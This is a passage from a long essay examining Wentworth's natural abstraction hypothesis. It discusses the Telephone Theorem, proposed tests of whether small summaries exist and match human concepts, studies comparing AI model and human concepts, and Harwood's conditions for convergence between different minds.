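This system passes or fails depending on the precision a tester demands. A few numbers can replace the original 1,500 for rough predictions, but the best precision the computer allows requires about 120, or 8% of the original. The result was also partly known in advance because, as Wentworth pointed out, a standard algorithm already calculates such potentials from a compact summary.

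He listed chaos and discreteness as the two main cases where the method would fail. Derivatives grow without limit in chaotic systems and don't exist for systems that jump between separate states. He added that chaos is probably responsible for much of the real world's abstractability, so the method fails on many of the systems that matter most to the hypothesis.

In a 2022 update on his plans, Wentworth also reported that he and Jeffery Andrade had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The attempt "basically did not work", whereas a related one on an image-generating network worked quite well. Neither result is much evidence about abstractability without a written account of the method, since a calculation can fail either because the summary is large or because the calculation missed a small one.

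### The Telephone Theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) presents a theorem that information is either conserved or lost in the long run. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. In a physical system, information passes through successive layers of matter. For example, a toaster's heat affects a thermometer across the room only through many layers of air.

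Let M₁ be the original message and M₂, M₃ and so on the later layers, where each layer depends on earlier ones only through the layer just before it. According to the theorem, the information about M₁ that survives far along the chain is carried by a quantity that neighbouring layers have in common:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) in the limit of large n.

The proof has four steps:

1. Let Iₙ be the information that Mₙ contains about M₁. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so Iₙ₊₁ is never greater than Iₙ.
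2. Information cannot fall below zero. If I₁ is finite, the sequence must level off, and the loss at each step shrinks towards zero.
3. The loss at each step equals what Mₙ could still reveal about M₁ to somebody who already knows Mₙ₊₁. In the limit, Mₙ has nothing to add.
4. The two layers then support the same conclusions about the original, so P(M₁ | Mₙ) = P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁). This conditional distribution is the common quantity f.

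The equality need not hold exactly at any finite step. In Wentworth's example, someone measures a piece of string, cuts two new pieces to match it, and throws the original away. They repeat this with each new piece, so there are 1,024 pieces after ten rounds. If each cut has a random error of about 1 mm, no piece matches its predecessor exactly, but the errors largely cancel in the average, which drifts less with each round. After any number of rounds, the average still gives the original length to within about 1 mm.

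The theorem is correct and quite general, but it does not establish abstractability, because the surviving quantity f can be any size. If every layer of a chain copies a million independent numbers perfectly, all the conditions of the theorem hold and f contains a million numbers. Chaos and noise might rule out such chains in the real world, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. Wentworth later conceded that he had gone too far in calling the claim "basically proven".

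A reader of *The Telephone Theorem* summarized the result, uncharitably by his own account, as two points. The first, which is true by definition, is that the conditional distribution of M₁ given Mₙ is enough to predict M₁ from Mₙ. The second is that information cannot keep disappearing forever. He found the proof non-trivial but doubted that it offered a way to find quantities like temperature in general systems.

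He also noticed that the theorem summarises the wrong end of the chain. It describes what to keep from a distant layer to infer the state of the original object, whereas abstractability concerns what to keep from the object to predict distant things. For Gaussian variables the two summaries have the same dimension, so the difference doesn't matter there, but other systems need a separate argument.

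### Finite distances

The other limitation is that the theorem concerns infinitely long chains. Erik Jenner and colleagues give the example of a gear, whose rotation speed is useful to somebody a few feet away but is lost to noise long before any trace of it could reach another galaxy. Most concepts that people use are like this, so a summary of what survives forever would probably leave out nearly all of them.

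A simple calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a Gaussian signal passes through a chain in which each layer has a correlation of 0.99 with the one before. The signal shares 1.2 bits with the layer reached after 10 steps, about 0.1 bits after 100, and practically nothing after 1,000. The theorem describes only the final state, in which no information is left, but an observer ten layers away could still use most of the signal.

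This also makes the theorem hard to use in a test. No measurement at a finite distance can contradict a statement about the limit, so a prediction has to specify the distance. Wentworth agreed with the criticism and later said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) describes one attempt to handle finite distances. A natural latent is a latent variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another and can be recovered from different subsets of those parts. The post first shows that jointly Gaussian systems contain no useful exact natural latents, except in degenerate cases. Researchers therefore have to allow some error, and how much they allow determines the latent's dimension. The best approximate latent represents the strongly correlated pairs and ignores the weak ones completely.

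Correlations weaken with distance, so the post predicts that concepts shared by distant observers lose components one at a time, in sudden steps, instead of blurring gradually. Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025) find similar transitions in a related Gaussian problem, where the best encoding of a signal gains dimensions at distinct points as it is allowed to store more information. A researcher could look for these steps by measuring the same two regions at many separations. A smooth decline would count against the prediction, but not against abstractability, which only requires that there be few components.

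### Dependence on the choice of variables

The amount of information two variables share can depend on how we describe the system. Let X and Y be Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. They share −½ log₂(1 − 0.64), or about 0.74 bits.

The sum S = X + Y and the difference D = X − Y describe the same system. The covariance of S and D equals the variance of X minus the variance of Y, which is zero. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so S and D share no information. S and D together determine X and Y, so nothing has been lost. The information that X and Y had in common is now in S alone.

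Erik Jenner and colleagues raise this as a general problem for definitions based on redundant or distant information. Their example is a pair of particles whose positions are related. Physicists commonly describe such a pair either by the two positions or by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and there may be redundant information in one description but not the other.

Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts. Variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space make no sense, and an animal's senses would not mix them that way. People can still describe each patch in different ways, but that doesn't change how much information the patches share.

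Jenner was not convinced that reasonable descriptions always respect locality. Describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seemed very reasonable to him, yet each of those variables depends on particles throughout the system. He also pointed out that many overlapping local changes, made one after another, can add up to a change that involves the whole system.

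Wentworth's reply works for a test that compares two regions of space, because S and D are not in different places and so can't serve as the nearby part and the distant part. Canonical correlations also stay the same under any reversible linear change of variables inside each region. Jenner's objection has more force against a method that accepts any list of variables and searches for redundancy among them, because the result could depend on how the list's writer chose the variables. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing the regions by position before measuring anything.

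### Does even temperature depend on the observer?

In 2026 a critic trained in physics and the philosophy of physics extended the challenge to the gas in a box, the standard example of a natural abstraction. The critic argued that going from molecules to quantities like temperature requires choices that the physics does not determine.

Entropy is the main example. Boltzmann defined it by counting the microscopic arrangements compatible with a large-scale description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements, and physicists first have to divide the possibilities into cells, which is called coarse-graining. The size of the cells is arbitrary, so the value of the entropy is too. If physicists track the exact probability distribution without any cells, the entropy of an isolated gas never increases. The critic concluded that different observers could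 choose different cells and so arrive at different abstractions.

The arbitrary cell size does not affect information at a distance. The information shared by X and Y equals the entropy of X plus the entropy of Y, minus their joint entropy. Halving the width of small cells adds one bit per variable to each of these entropies, and the additions cancel.

The constant entropy of an isolated gas is a more serious problem. In classical physics, the exact positions and velocities of the molecules now determine their exact positions and velocities at every later time. A perfectly isolated classical gas therefore loses no information, however chaotic it is. A summary of a few numbers would omit nearly all the information that the present state contains about the future, and would be sufficient only if something blurred the exact positions and velocities.

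In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth attributes the blurring to quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies. If so, the loss of information comes from physics, not from an observer's choice. Limited measurements have a similar effect, and differences in precision between observers hardly matter. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty, so ten extra decimal places keep a measurement useful for only about 33 more collisions, which a molecule in ordinary air goes through in a few billionths of a second. After that, observers with good and poor instruments are left with the same few quantities.

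This also answers the suggestion that someone with unusual interests would need a different summary. Wentworth was asked whether pressure would still be a natural abstraction for someone who cared only about the position of one particular molecule. He said it would, because caring about the molecule doesn't make its position predictable, and the usual large-scale quantities still summarise what the earlier state of the gas reveals about the later one.

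The critic also pointed out that no single microscopic quantity underlies temperature, since it corresponds to the average energy of motion in a simple gas but to something different in radiation. This matters for whether "temperature" is one concept or several, but it doesn't threaten abstractability, which requires each system to have a small summary, even if the summaries differ between systems.

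The critic also argued that the laws of motion alone do not explain why entropy rises towards the future. Physicists have to add an assumption about how the universe began. A test of abstractability also needs an assumption about starting states, though a smaller one, because shared information depends on the range of those states. If every simulated box starts with exactly the same energy, measuring it provides no information, so it drops out of the summary. If the energy varies from box to box, it may be the most informative number. The objection therefore shows that a tester has to specify the starting states and the sources of noise, which the physics does not supply, but it does not refute abstractability.

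### A criterion that could refute the claim

A better test compares the size of the summary with the size of the boundary. Comparing it with the total number of variables can make the test too easy. A cube of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells has a billion cells, but only about six million are on its surface. If cells interact only with their neighbours, the surface already contains all the information the cube can pass to distant places. The cube would therefore pass a limit of 1% of its variables automatically, even if every surface cell carried independent information to those places.

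Example – A test that abstractability could fail

For the test, supporters and sceptics each nominate 200 simulated systems with local interactions, including gases, fluids, solids, circuits and models of living tissue. A researcher draws 200 of the 400 at random, and nobody may remove a system because it is chaotic. The researcher publishes each system's range of starting states and sources of noise in advance.

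In each system, the researcher marks out two cubes, each with at least 1,000 variables on its boundary, separated by five times their width. If the cubes share less than one bit of information, the researcher reports the system separately and draws a replacement, because any summary of so little information would be small.

The summary may contain at most 20 numbers (2% of the boundary or less) and must be a smooth function of the variables in the first cube.

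A system passes if the summary keeps at least 90% of the information that the cubes share. If fewer than 80 of the 200 systems pass, the claim that most systems on the list have small summaries at that distance fails.

If at least half of the full list had small summaries, a sample of 200 systems would rarely produce fewer than 80 passes by chance. A supporter might reply that five widths is too close, and that the summaries would be smaller at greater distances. That reply is legitimate if the supporter names the new distance before the researcher repeats the test. However, a claim that holds only at very large distances covers fewer of the things people have concepts for.

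A researcher can also repeat the test with larger cubes. If the number of dimensions needed to keep 90% of the information stays about the same, as in Wentworth's networks, the result supports abstractability more strongly than passing at one size would. If the number grows in proportion to the boundary, the original cubes passed only because the 20-number limit was lenient for their size.

The test is hard to run on chaotic systems because nobody has an efficient general method for estimating shared information in them. A researcher could run each simulation many times and train a neural network to predict the second cube, first from the whole of the first cube and then from a 20-number summary. But if the network misses some of the information in the full cube, the summary looks more complete than it is. If training doesn't find the best summary, the system may fail the test even though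 a good summary exists. Running the same procedure on linear Gaussian networks, where the formula gives the exact answer, would show how large these errors are.

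## What would refute the claim that the summaries match human concepts?

A system can pass the test for abstractability even if its summary matches no human concept. In Wentworth's linear networks, a few numbers appeared to be enough to summarise what distant regions shared. But people have no concepts for the parts of a randomly wired network, as Rohin Shah noted in his newsletter, so the result is little evidence about human-compatibility. To test human-compatibility, researchers have to compare a familiar system's summaries with the concepts people use for it.

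The researcher must compute the summaries from the physics, without using human labels, and fix the list before comparing it with human concepts. Suppose a simulation of a pond has 1,000 candidate quantities. If the researcher picks ten because they resemble things like a wave, a fish or a leaf, and calls those the natural abstractions, all ten will match human concepts because they were chosen to. If an algorithm instead selects ten quantities by how much information they carry about distant parts of the pond, and people recognise three, the match is 30%, which is evidence because it could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

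People can find a theme in almost any collection of pictures, so the comparison also needs decoys. These are quantities as simple as the summaries that carry no information to distant places. The people doing the matching should not know which quantities are decoys.

### The abstraction thermometer

Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer" that would automate the computing step, so that researchers could apply the thermometer to the real world. One reviewer of his 2021 post complained that Wentworth had not explained what would count as success or failure.

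A negative reading could take two forms. The instrument might return summaries that match no human concept, or people might have concepts that match none of its summaries. Each needs its own score:

recognition = summaries that people recognise ÷ all summaries returned

coverage = human concepts that match a summary ÷ all human concepts tested

Read literally, Wentworth's word "exactly" requires both scores to be 100%. His more cautious statement, that most human concepts are natural, requires only coverage above 50%.

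Example – Two negative readings

A researcher randomly selects 300 of the words that people on a stretch of coast use for the things around them, then switches on the instrument to analyse a year of recordings from that coast.

Suppose it returns 100 summaries, and people recognise 90 of them and almost none of the decoys, but these 90 account for only 90 of the 300 words. Recognition is 90% but coverage is only 30%, so the claim that most of these people's concepts are natural has failed.

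Suppose instead that it returns 2,000 summaries, and 240 of them match 240 of the words. Coverage is 80%, which is consistent with the claim about most concepts, but recognition is only 12%, which refutes the "exactly" version.

A poor score could also come from a faulty instrument, so researchers would first check it on systems with known answers, such as a gas or a gearbox. Checking it against everyday concepts is riskier. Wentworth told AXRP that a mathematical definition of abstraction should robustly match what people intuitively consider abstractions. One of his examples was a water bottle, which contains an enormous number of particles but can be described with six numbers for its position and orientation, plus a few more for its lid. Using such examples to search for a definition is sensible, but if researchers adjust the algorithm until it returns "water bottle", water bottles can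 no longer count as evidence. They would have to test it on concepts they had set aside beforehand, preferably of a different kind, such as storms or families.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, measured what vision models share before asking people to interpret it. This is the right order, though they started from trained networks and not from physics. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision models, reduced the pattern of similarities in each model to 50 dimensions, and scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other models. They then asked people what, if anything, the 64 photographs that ranked highest on a dimension had in common. Raters found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared.

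Human-compatibility predicts this result, but human choices influenced the experiment. The photographs came from a database built around 1,854 categories of object, and many of the models were trained on human labels. The less shared dimensions also contributed as much to a model's pattern of similarities as the shared ones, so a good deal of what these models encode matches no concept that the raters could identify.

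### Summaries without a concept

Wentworth expects many summaries to have no word, since people use only some of the summaries available. Some are also too large to hold in mind, such as the distribution of DNA sequences in a species of tree, which helps predict what trees far away are like. People can still refer to that distribution and investigate it.

This reply gives up the one-to-one reading, but it is still falsifiable. Wentworth expects even the unfamiliar concepts of AI systems to be of a kind people can use, at least until the systems run on vastly larger hardware. It would count against this view if people could not learn a summary small enough to remember, however many examples they saw.

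Chess offers a partial test. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between the program's representations and human chess concepts. The test is only partial because a search that starts from human concepts can't find concepts that people lack.

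Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for those instead. Their method had four steps:

1. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with poorer ones, and computed a direction in the network's internal activity that scored higher along the preferred one. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
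2. They kept only teachable candidates, meaning those that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and apply to new positions. This removed 97.6% of them.
3. They kept a candidate only if patterns in AlphaZero's own games reproduced it better than patterns in human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest.
4. They turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all of them current or former world champions. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's solutions but no labels or explanations.

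In one position, most players would press their attack on the black king with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board.

Before seeing any solutions, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles between them. After studying the solutions, they solved 24 of 51 new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

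This is modest evidence that people can learn concepts they did not have before. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty and that the exercise may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. The filter for teachability may also have removed the concepts people were least likely to learn, so the study can't show how common those are. Nobody computed the concepts from the rules of chess, so they may not be summaries in Wentworth's sense.

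### Concepts without a summary

The claim is about most human concepts, so a few that match no summary would not refute it. Whether such exceptions refute it depends on how many there are and whether Wentworth's replies could explain away any number of them.

Daniel Filan raised the case of whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth answered that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that clusters can overlap. A whale is at the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. Its body shape is more like a fish's, but its genes and metabolism are a mammal's, and these matter for more of the questions biologists ask. On this account, a disputed borderline case doesn't count against the claim, and the concept "fish" would do so only if its central members had little in common.

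Traditional Polynesian navigation is a harder case. A commenter on the 2021 post, drawing on Edwin Hutchins's 1995 study of navigation, described how a navigator sailing between two islands imagines a third and tracks its direction against the stars. This method is best documented in neighbouring Micronesia. The third island need not exist, though some anthropologists took it for an emergency refuge. The navigators in turn had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above.

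The two methods contain much of the same information. Suppose a canoe sails in a straight line, and the reference island is 50 km directly to one side at the start. After x kilometres, the direction of the island has swung backwards by an angle θ, where

tan θ = x / 50.

After 50 km the angle is 45°. A navigator who knows the angle therefore knows the distance travelled, and a sailor with a map can work out the angle.

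Wentworth replied to the commenter that needs and values affect which abstractions people choose, but not which ones are available. This explains why the two groups think differently, but it still predicts that either group should be able to learn the other's concepts with enough practice, and that the instrument should return both methods or one summary that both express. The reply would fail if the navigators' concept relied on a quantity that revealed nothing about the canoe's position or anything else at a distance.

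The same commenter used land ownership to argue that concepts depend on the tasks they serve. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes were invented, owners could have used this rule to stop them flying overhead, so the law changed.

Wentworth replied that the concept had not changed. He argued that people are bad at defining their concepts, and that the old rule was a rough boundary they corrected when it failed in a new situation. Similarly, when people first saw under a microscope that wood is made of cells, they didn't conclude that the things they had called trees were something else.

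If the legal definition was only a poor proxy for the concept of trespass, the concept should vary less than the law does. People who know neither rule should mostly agree on whether an aircraft at 10,000 metres is trespassing, even if they live in countries with different laws. If their judgements follow the local rule instead, the concept comes from the rule, and Wentworth's reply fails for this case.

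Ownership is also peculiar because two physically identical fields can have different owners. The difference is in fences, registers and people's memories. Another commenter suggested, and Wentworth agreed, that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it, since it then helps predict events far away. But counting such concepts makes high coverage too easy to achieve. If every workshop priced its gears by the phase of the moon on the day they were made, that phase would also help predict events far away. A tester should therefore report separately any concept that has a summary only because people act on it.

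The commenter who made this suggestion also doubted that justice could be recovered as trees might be. Part of justice may be natural, because any group of agents that trade and cooperate faces similar problems. But human ideas of justice probably also depend on complicated social instincts shaped by accidents of evolution. A researcher could test this by simulating agents without human instincts, computing summaries of their dealings, and checking whether people recognise any of the summaries as just or unjust. If only a narrow part of justice appears, such as repaying favours, most of the human concept has no summary in the simulated world.

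Wentworth treats people's failure to understand one another as the sign of a missing abstraction. Two people who dispute whether a tax is just usually do understand each other, so arguments about justice don't settle whether the claim is false. The evidence against it would be stronger if they agreed on all the facts and still couldn't work out what they disagreed about.

### Values and the things people value

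Wentworth distinguishes human values from their inputs, which are the things people care about, such as forests, friends and liberty. In symbols, a person's ranking of outcomes is

V(f₁, f₂, …, fₖ),

where each f describes one of those things and V determines how much each matters. Wentworth's claim is about the inputs. His probability of at least 85% covers the inputs and the hypothesis together, and was about 70% at first. When a summary of his work applied the 70% to human values themselves, he corrected it. He gave no figure for V, about which he was less certain.

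Two people can have all the same concepts as inputs to their values and still value things differently. A farmer and a conservationist may have the same concepts of forest and wheat field but disagree about how much wheat a hectare of forest is worth, and facts about the forest don't settle the disagreement. Knowing the inputs would still help researchers, because they could ignore all the value functions that depend on the state of individual particles.

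The claim about inputs would be weakened if people cared about many things that have no small summary. Original paintings are a possible example, because people pay far more for an original than for a perfect copy. A supporter could answer that buyers value the painting's history, which survives in records and memories, but this again makes the summary depend on people. The claim about V would fail if the exchange rate between goods such as forest and wheat varied smoothly from one society to the next, with no rate standing out.

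Another commenter gave a reason from neuroscience to expect the inputs to do better. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, may learn concepts by one general method that picks up regularities in the world. Other parts of the brain have many specialised structures that evolution shaped in much finer detail. If values depend heavily on those structures, an instrument that recovered every human concept of an object could still miss human values.

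### Learning a word from one or two examples

Wentworth's main positive argument for human-compatibility is fast word learning, which he also used to argue for discreteness. He told AXRP that a baby needs only one or two examples to learn "apple". There are 2ⁿ possible images of n bits, and 2^(2ⁿ) ways to sort them into apples and everything else. For black-and-white images of just 10 × 10 pixels, that means 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10³⁰. A learner with no preference among the ways of sorting them would need a label for every image.

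Children must therefore start with a strong preference for some concepts over others. If the candidates do not overlap, one example is enough to pick the right one, however long the list is. If they do overlap, as "apple", "fruit" and "red thing" do, a few more examples are needed to separate them. (The figure of one or two is generous, since toddlers often call other animals "dog" too.)

The calculation is sound, but it doesn't establish where the preference comes from. Wentworth says children favour natural abstractions, but they would also learn fast if they favoured whatever human brains evolved to notice, or whatever their parents point at and name.

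Filan mentioned a result that slightly favours Wentworth's answer. Neural networks can memorise random pixels with random labels, but this takes them longer than learning real images. The preference for structure is therefore not confined to brains. However, real images have many regularities that random pixels lack, and information at a distance is only one of them.

Example – Teaching summaries and decoys

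A researcher simulates an unfamiliar fluid and computes 20 summaries of its behaviour, along with 20 decoys that are equally simple and equally easy to see but carry no information about distant parts of the fluid. Volunteers learn an invented word for each summary and decoy from three short films, then try to apply it to new films.

If the volunteers learn the words for the summaries much faster than the other set, natural abstractions explain that difference and visibility and simplicity do not. If they learn both sets equally fast, how quickly children learn words is no longer evidence for human-compatibility.

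### Comparing the concepts of people and models

Experiments with neural networks can separate some of these explanations, because a network doesn't have a human brain and was not raised by parents. Researchers often use an odd-one-out task, in which a person or a model receives three objects and chooses the one least like the others. They then use millions of these choices to derive a short list of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", that predicts the answers.

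Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects from language models, including some that also process images. They derived 66 interpretable dimensions that grouped the objects much as people do. They concluded that the models' concepts were fundamentally similar to human ones, though not identical.

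Comparing individual dimensions can reveal differences that are not visible in an overall score. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared 4.7 million human choices with 20 million from VGG-16, an older image classifier. The correlation between the two patterns of similarity was 0.55, so one accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. Human choices depended mostly on what an object is, whereas the network relied more on how it looks. Cages and mesh also scored high on the network's nearest equivalent of "animal". People and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions.

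Two studies of words found similarly mixed results. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories in the 1970s. The models' groupings scored about 0.55 at their best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories. But most of the models barely reflected how typical people consider each item to be of its category, such as a robin for "bird". The correlations were below 0.2.

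Shani and colleagues also concluded that human categories are less efficient summaries than the models' groupings. If that held generally, it would count against human-compatibility, which implies that human concepts are good summaries. But they measured the loss of meaning by how widely a category's members were spread in the model's own internal space. Groupings computed in that space have an advantage on this measure, and the measure isn't directly connected to information at a distance.

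In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four language models rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. For each model and scale, they tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales such as emotion. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual scales.

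A sceptic can take this as a sign that the models match people only where their data describe human experience well. A supporter can answer that which body part people use to handle a flower is more a fact about people than about flowers, so nobody should expect every mind to learn it. That answer is reasonable for movement, but less so for shape and colour.

### Natural and symbolic input

In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of the input affects a network's resemblance to people. They trained networks on 43 memory tasks, such as deciding whether two objects in a sequence belong to the same category. Some networks received images processed by a pretrained vision network. The others received a symbolic code for each object's category, identity, position, rotation and size.

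The researchers then compared the networks' pattern of right and wrong answers with that of human volunteers on 12 of the tasks, with 20 volunteers per task. The correlation with people was 0.199 higher for networks that received images, and the advantage appeared in all 18 conditions. The best models reached 64% of the consistency that people showed with one another.

The symbolic networks did worse, even though their input contained the human categories ready-made, because the code makes every object equally different from every other. In that code, a car is no more like a truck than like a pear, whereas human mistakes depend on such resemblances. When the researchers took the memory component of a symbolic network and retrained only its connections to the input and output on images, its correlation with people rose to 0.446, almost the same as the 0.452 of a network trained on images throughout.

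The study can't separate the effect of images from that of pretraining. When the vision network had random weights, the models barely learned the tasks, and their resemblance to people almost disappeared. The study also measured behaviour, and different internal concepts could produce the same behaviour.

### Why human data makes a match weak evidence

Most of these models learned from text that people wrote or images that people labelled. These data already contain human concepts, which a model can copy whether or not they are natural. In 2021, John Maxwell saw this as a reason for optimism, since a model that has to predict English captions is under pressure to learn the concepts English speakers use. That may be useful for alignment, but it also makes a match between the model's concepts and ours weak evidence for human-compatibility.

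The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a language model has a 95% chance of matching human concepts if these are natural, and a 90% chance if they are not, because it copies them from text. A match then multiplies the odds in favour of human-compatibility by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. For a system that has had no contact with human data, the chances might be 60% and 10%, and a match would multiply the odds by six. (The percentages are only illustrations.)

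*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) illustrates the difficulty of testing this claim. It reports that models trained only to predict text develop concepts that predict human judgements and resemble patterns of brain activity, and it concludes that such concepts can arise without experience of the physical world. But the human-compatibility claim is that the physical world is supposed to be the source of the concepts, and these models had access only to what people had written about it.

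In an older study, *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a vision model's training data and objective had a large effect on how well it matched human judgements of similarity, while its size and architecture had almost none. The models represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A supporter of the hypothesis would expect roughly this result, because being royal, like being owned, is hardly a physical property.

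Removing labels only partly removes human influence from the training data. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the vision network that produced the most human-like behaviour was DINOv3, which learns from images without labels or captions. This suggests that human-like behaviour does not require explicit labels. But people took most of the photographs such networks learn from, and people tend to photograph things they have names for and centre them in the picture.

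Stronger evidence would come from data that people had no part in selecting. Researchers could place cameras, microphones and weather sensors at random locations, or use simulated worlds with no inhabitants. They would have to avoid scenes full of human artefacts, since people shape chairs to fit their concept of a chair. They would also have to choose the network and the method of extracting its concepts before seeing how well those concepts matched human ones.

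AlphaZero comes closest to meeting these conditions, because it had no human games to copy. However, people invented chess, and its rules already distinguish a king from a pawn. A network trained on hydrophone recordings from the open ocean would not be given such distinctions. If it developed separate representations of waves, rain and whales, that would be much better evidence than a language model's ability to use those words. If it predicted the sounds well using small summaries that people could not recognise or learn, that would count against human-compatibility.

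## What would refute the claim that different minds converge?

Two cognitive systems with different concepts would seem to be evidence against convergence. Alfred Harwood looked for such pairs in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He found several, but expected supporters to excuse each one by pointing to some difference between the two systems. He concluded that when systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar.

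### Harwood's four conditions

Suppose two systems have the same goals and explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through an otherwise identical black-and-white camera. Only the first forms a concept of blue. Harwood thinks few people would count this against the hypothesis, because the second camera never recorded colour. Convergence therefore seems to require similar senses.

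The second condition is a similar environment, which he illustrates with an inhabitant of North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid contact with the outside world. The islander probably has no concept of a laptop, but has never come across one either. If he moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop for ten hours a day and still lacked the concept, that would be evidence that "laptop" is not a natural abstraction.

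For the third condition, Harwood invented a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. The player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million timesteps, the player scores one point for each black pixel in the top half and one for each white pixel in the bottom half.

One perfect program has two rules for each pixel, one for white and one for black, making 72 in total. Another sorts the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half" and needs only four. Training that penalises long programs should produce the second, while training without the penalty could produce the first. A supporter would say that the two systems faced different pressures, so the third condition is that the systems have similar constraints and selection pressures. These constraints include physical limits. Harwood doubts that a tarantula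 could form the concept of Bulgaria, even after lectures on Bulgarian history.

The fourth condition is similar goals. Honeybees have a concept of the dance that tells them where to find nectar, and people don't form that concept by default. A supporter of the hypothesis can answer that people can learn it from a description. Harwood replies that people will learn it only if they want to understand bees, and that researchers needed years of study. Bees also differ from people in their senses and brains, so he went back to the pixel game to isolate the effect of goals.

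Player A has the original goal. Player B scores one point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Both must use short programs. Harwood expects A to form concepts of the two halves and B to form concepts of the rim and the square.

These concepts are statistically independent, because each half of the board contains 18 pixels and eight of them are in the inner square. A board that is perfect for A therefore earns B 18 of 36 points, the average for a random board.

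Harwood says that with all four conditions attached, the hypothesis comes dangerously close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the claim that systems will converge if they "are exactly the same in every respect".

The claim is not trivial yet, because systems that meet all four conditions can still differ. Erik Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the possible rearrangements of five objects. Different networks learned different representations, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data. The experimenters explained that the group's mathematics determines a family of representations, and each network uses some of them. This result counts against the claim that matched systems learn identical summaries, but it fits the claim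 that they draw on a common pool.

### Which conditions supporters accept

A commenter who defended the hypothesis under Harwood's post fully accepted only one of the four conditions, that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. The commenter argued that different senses make convergence harder, but that a more capable system can overcome this. People can't see infrared, microwaves or radio waves, but all three became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

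The commenter rejected the conditions on constraints and goals, saying that a lack of convergence across different pressures, constraints or goals would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. But the commenter added a requirement that the environment and the pressures reward fairly general-purpose abilities, and that the system acquire them.

This reply makes the camera case testable. A black-and-white camera may record a blue ball and a red ball as the same grey, but with a blue filter over the lens, the red ball goes dark and the blue one stays bright. Suppose blue balls are heavier, so that colour matters to the task. If a capable system could use the filter and still never came to track anything like blue, the limits of its camera would no longer explain the failure.

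Another commenter mentioned Tadoma, a method in which deafblind people follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. It shows that people can reach familiar concepts through unusual senses, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of mind, since Tadoma users have human brains and human teachers.

### Subsets of a common pool

The defender's main reply was that a fully general system must be able to use nearly all of an environment's natural abstractions, while a weaker system uses only a subset. Two weak systems use more similar subsets when they have similar senses or goals.

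On this account, players A and B differ because both are narrow. But nothing about the board makes the pool small. The starting colours are random and no pixel affects another, so no part of the board carries information about distant parts that a concept could summarise. There are about 34 billion ways to divide 36 pixels into two groups, and each would be useful for some goal. If all these divisions are natural, sharing the pool means almost nothing, but if none are, A and B both play perfectly with unnatural concepts.

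A supporter can fairly answer that the hypothesis is about worlds with more structure than this. Another commenter argued that a real environment has a few levers that control its long-term conditions, so systems with long-term goals will try to control the same ones. A change to the game shows how this could work.

Example – A board made of tiles

Suppose each 3-by-3 quarter of the board is a solid tile, either all black or all white. Flipping any pixel flips its whole tile, and each move deducts a tiny fraction of a point.

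Player A can still make the top two tiles black and the bottom two white, which earns 36 points before costs. Each tile contains five pixels of the rim and four of the inner square, so a white tile earns Player B five points and a black one earns four. B's best possible score is therefore only 20, from four white tiles, and a random board earns B 18 on average.

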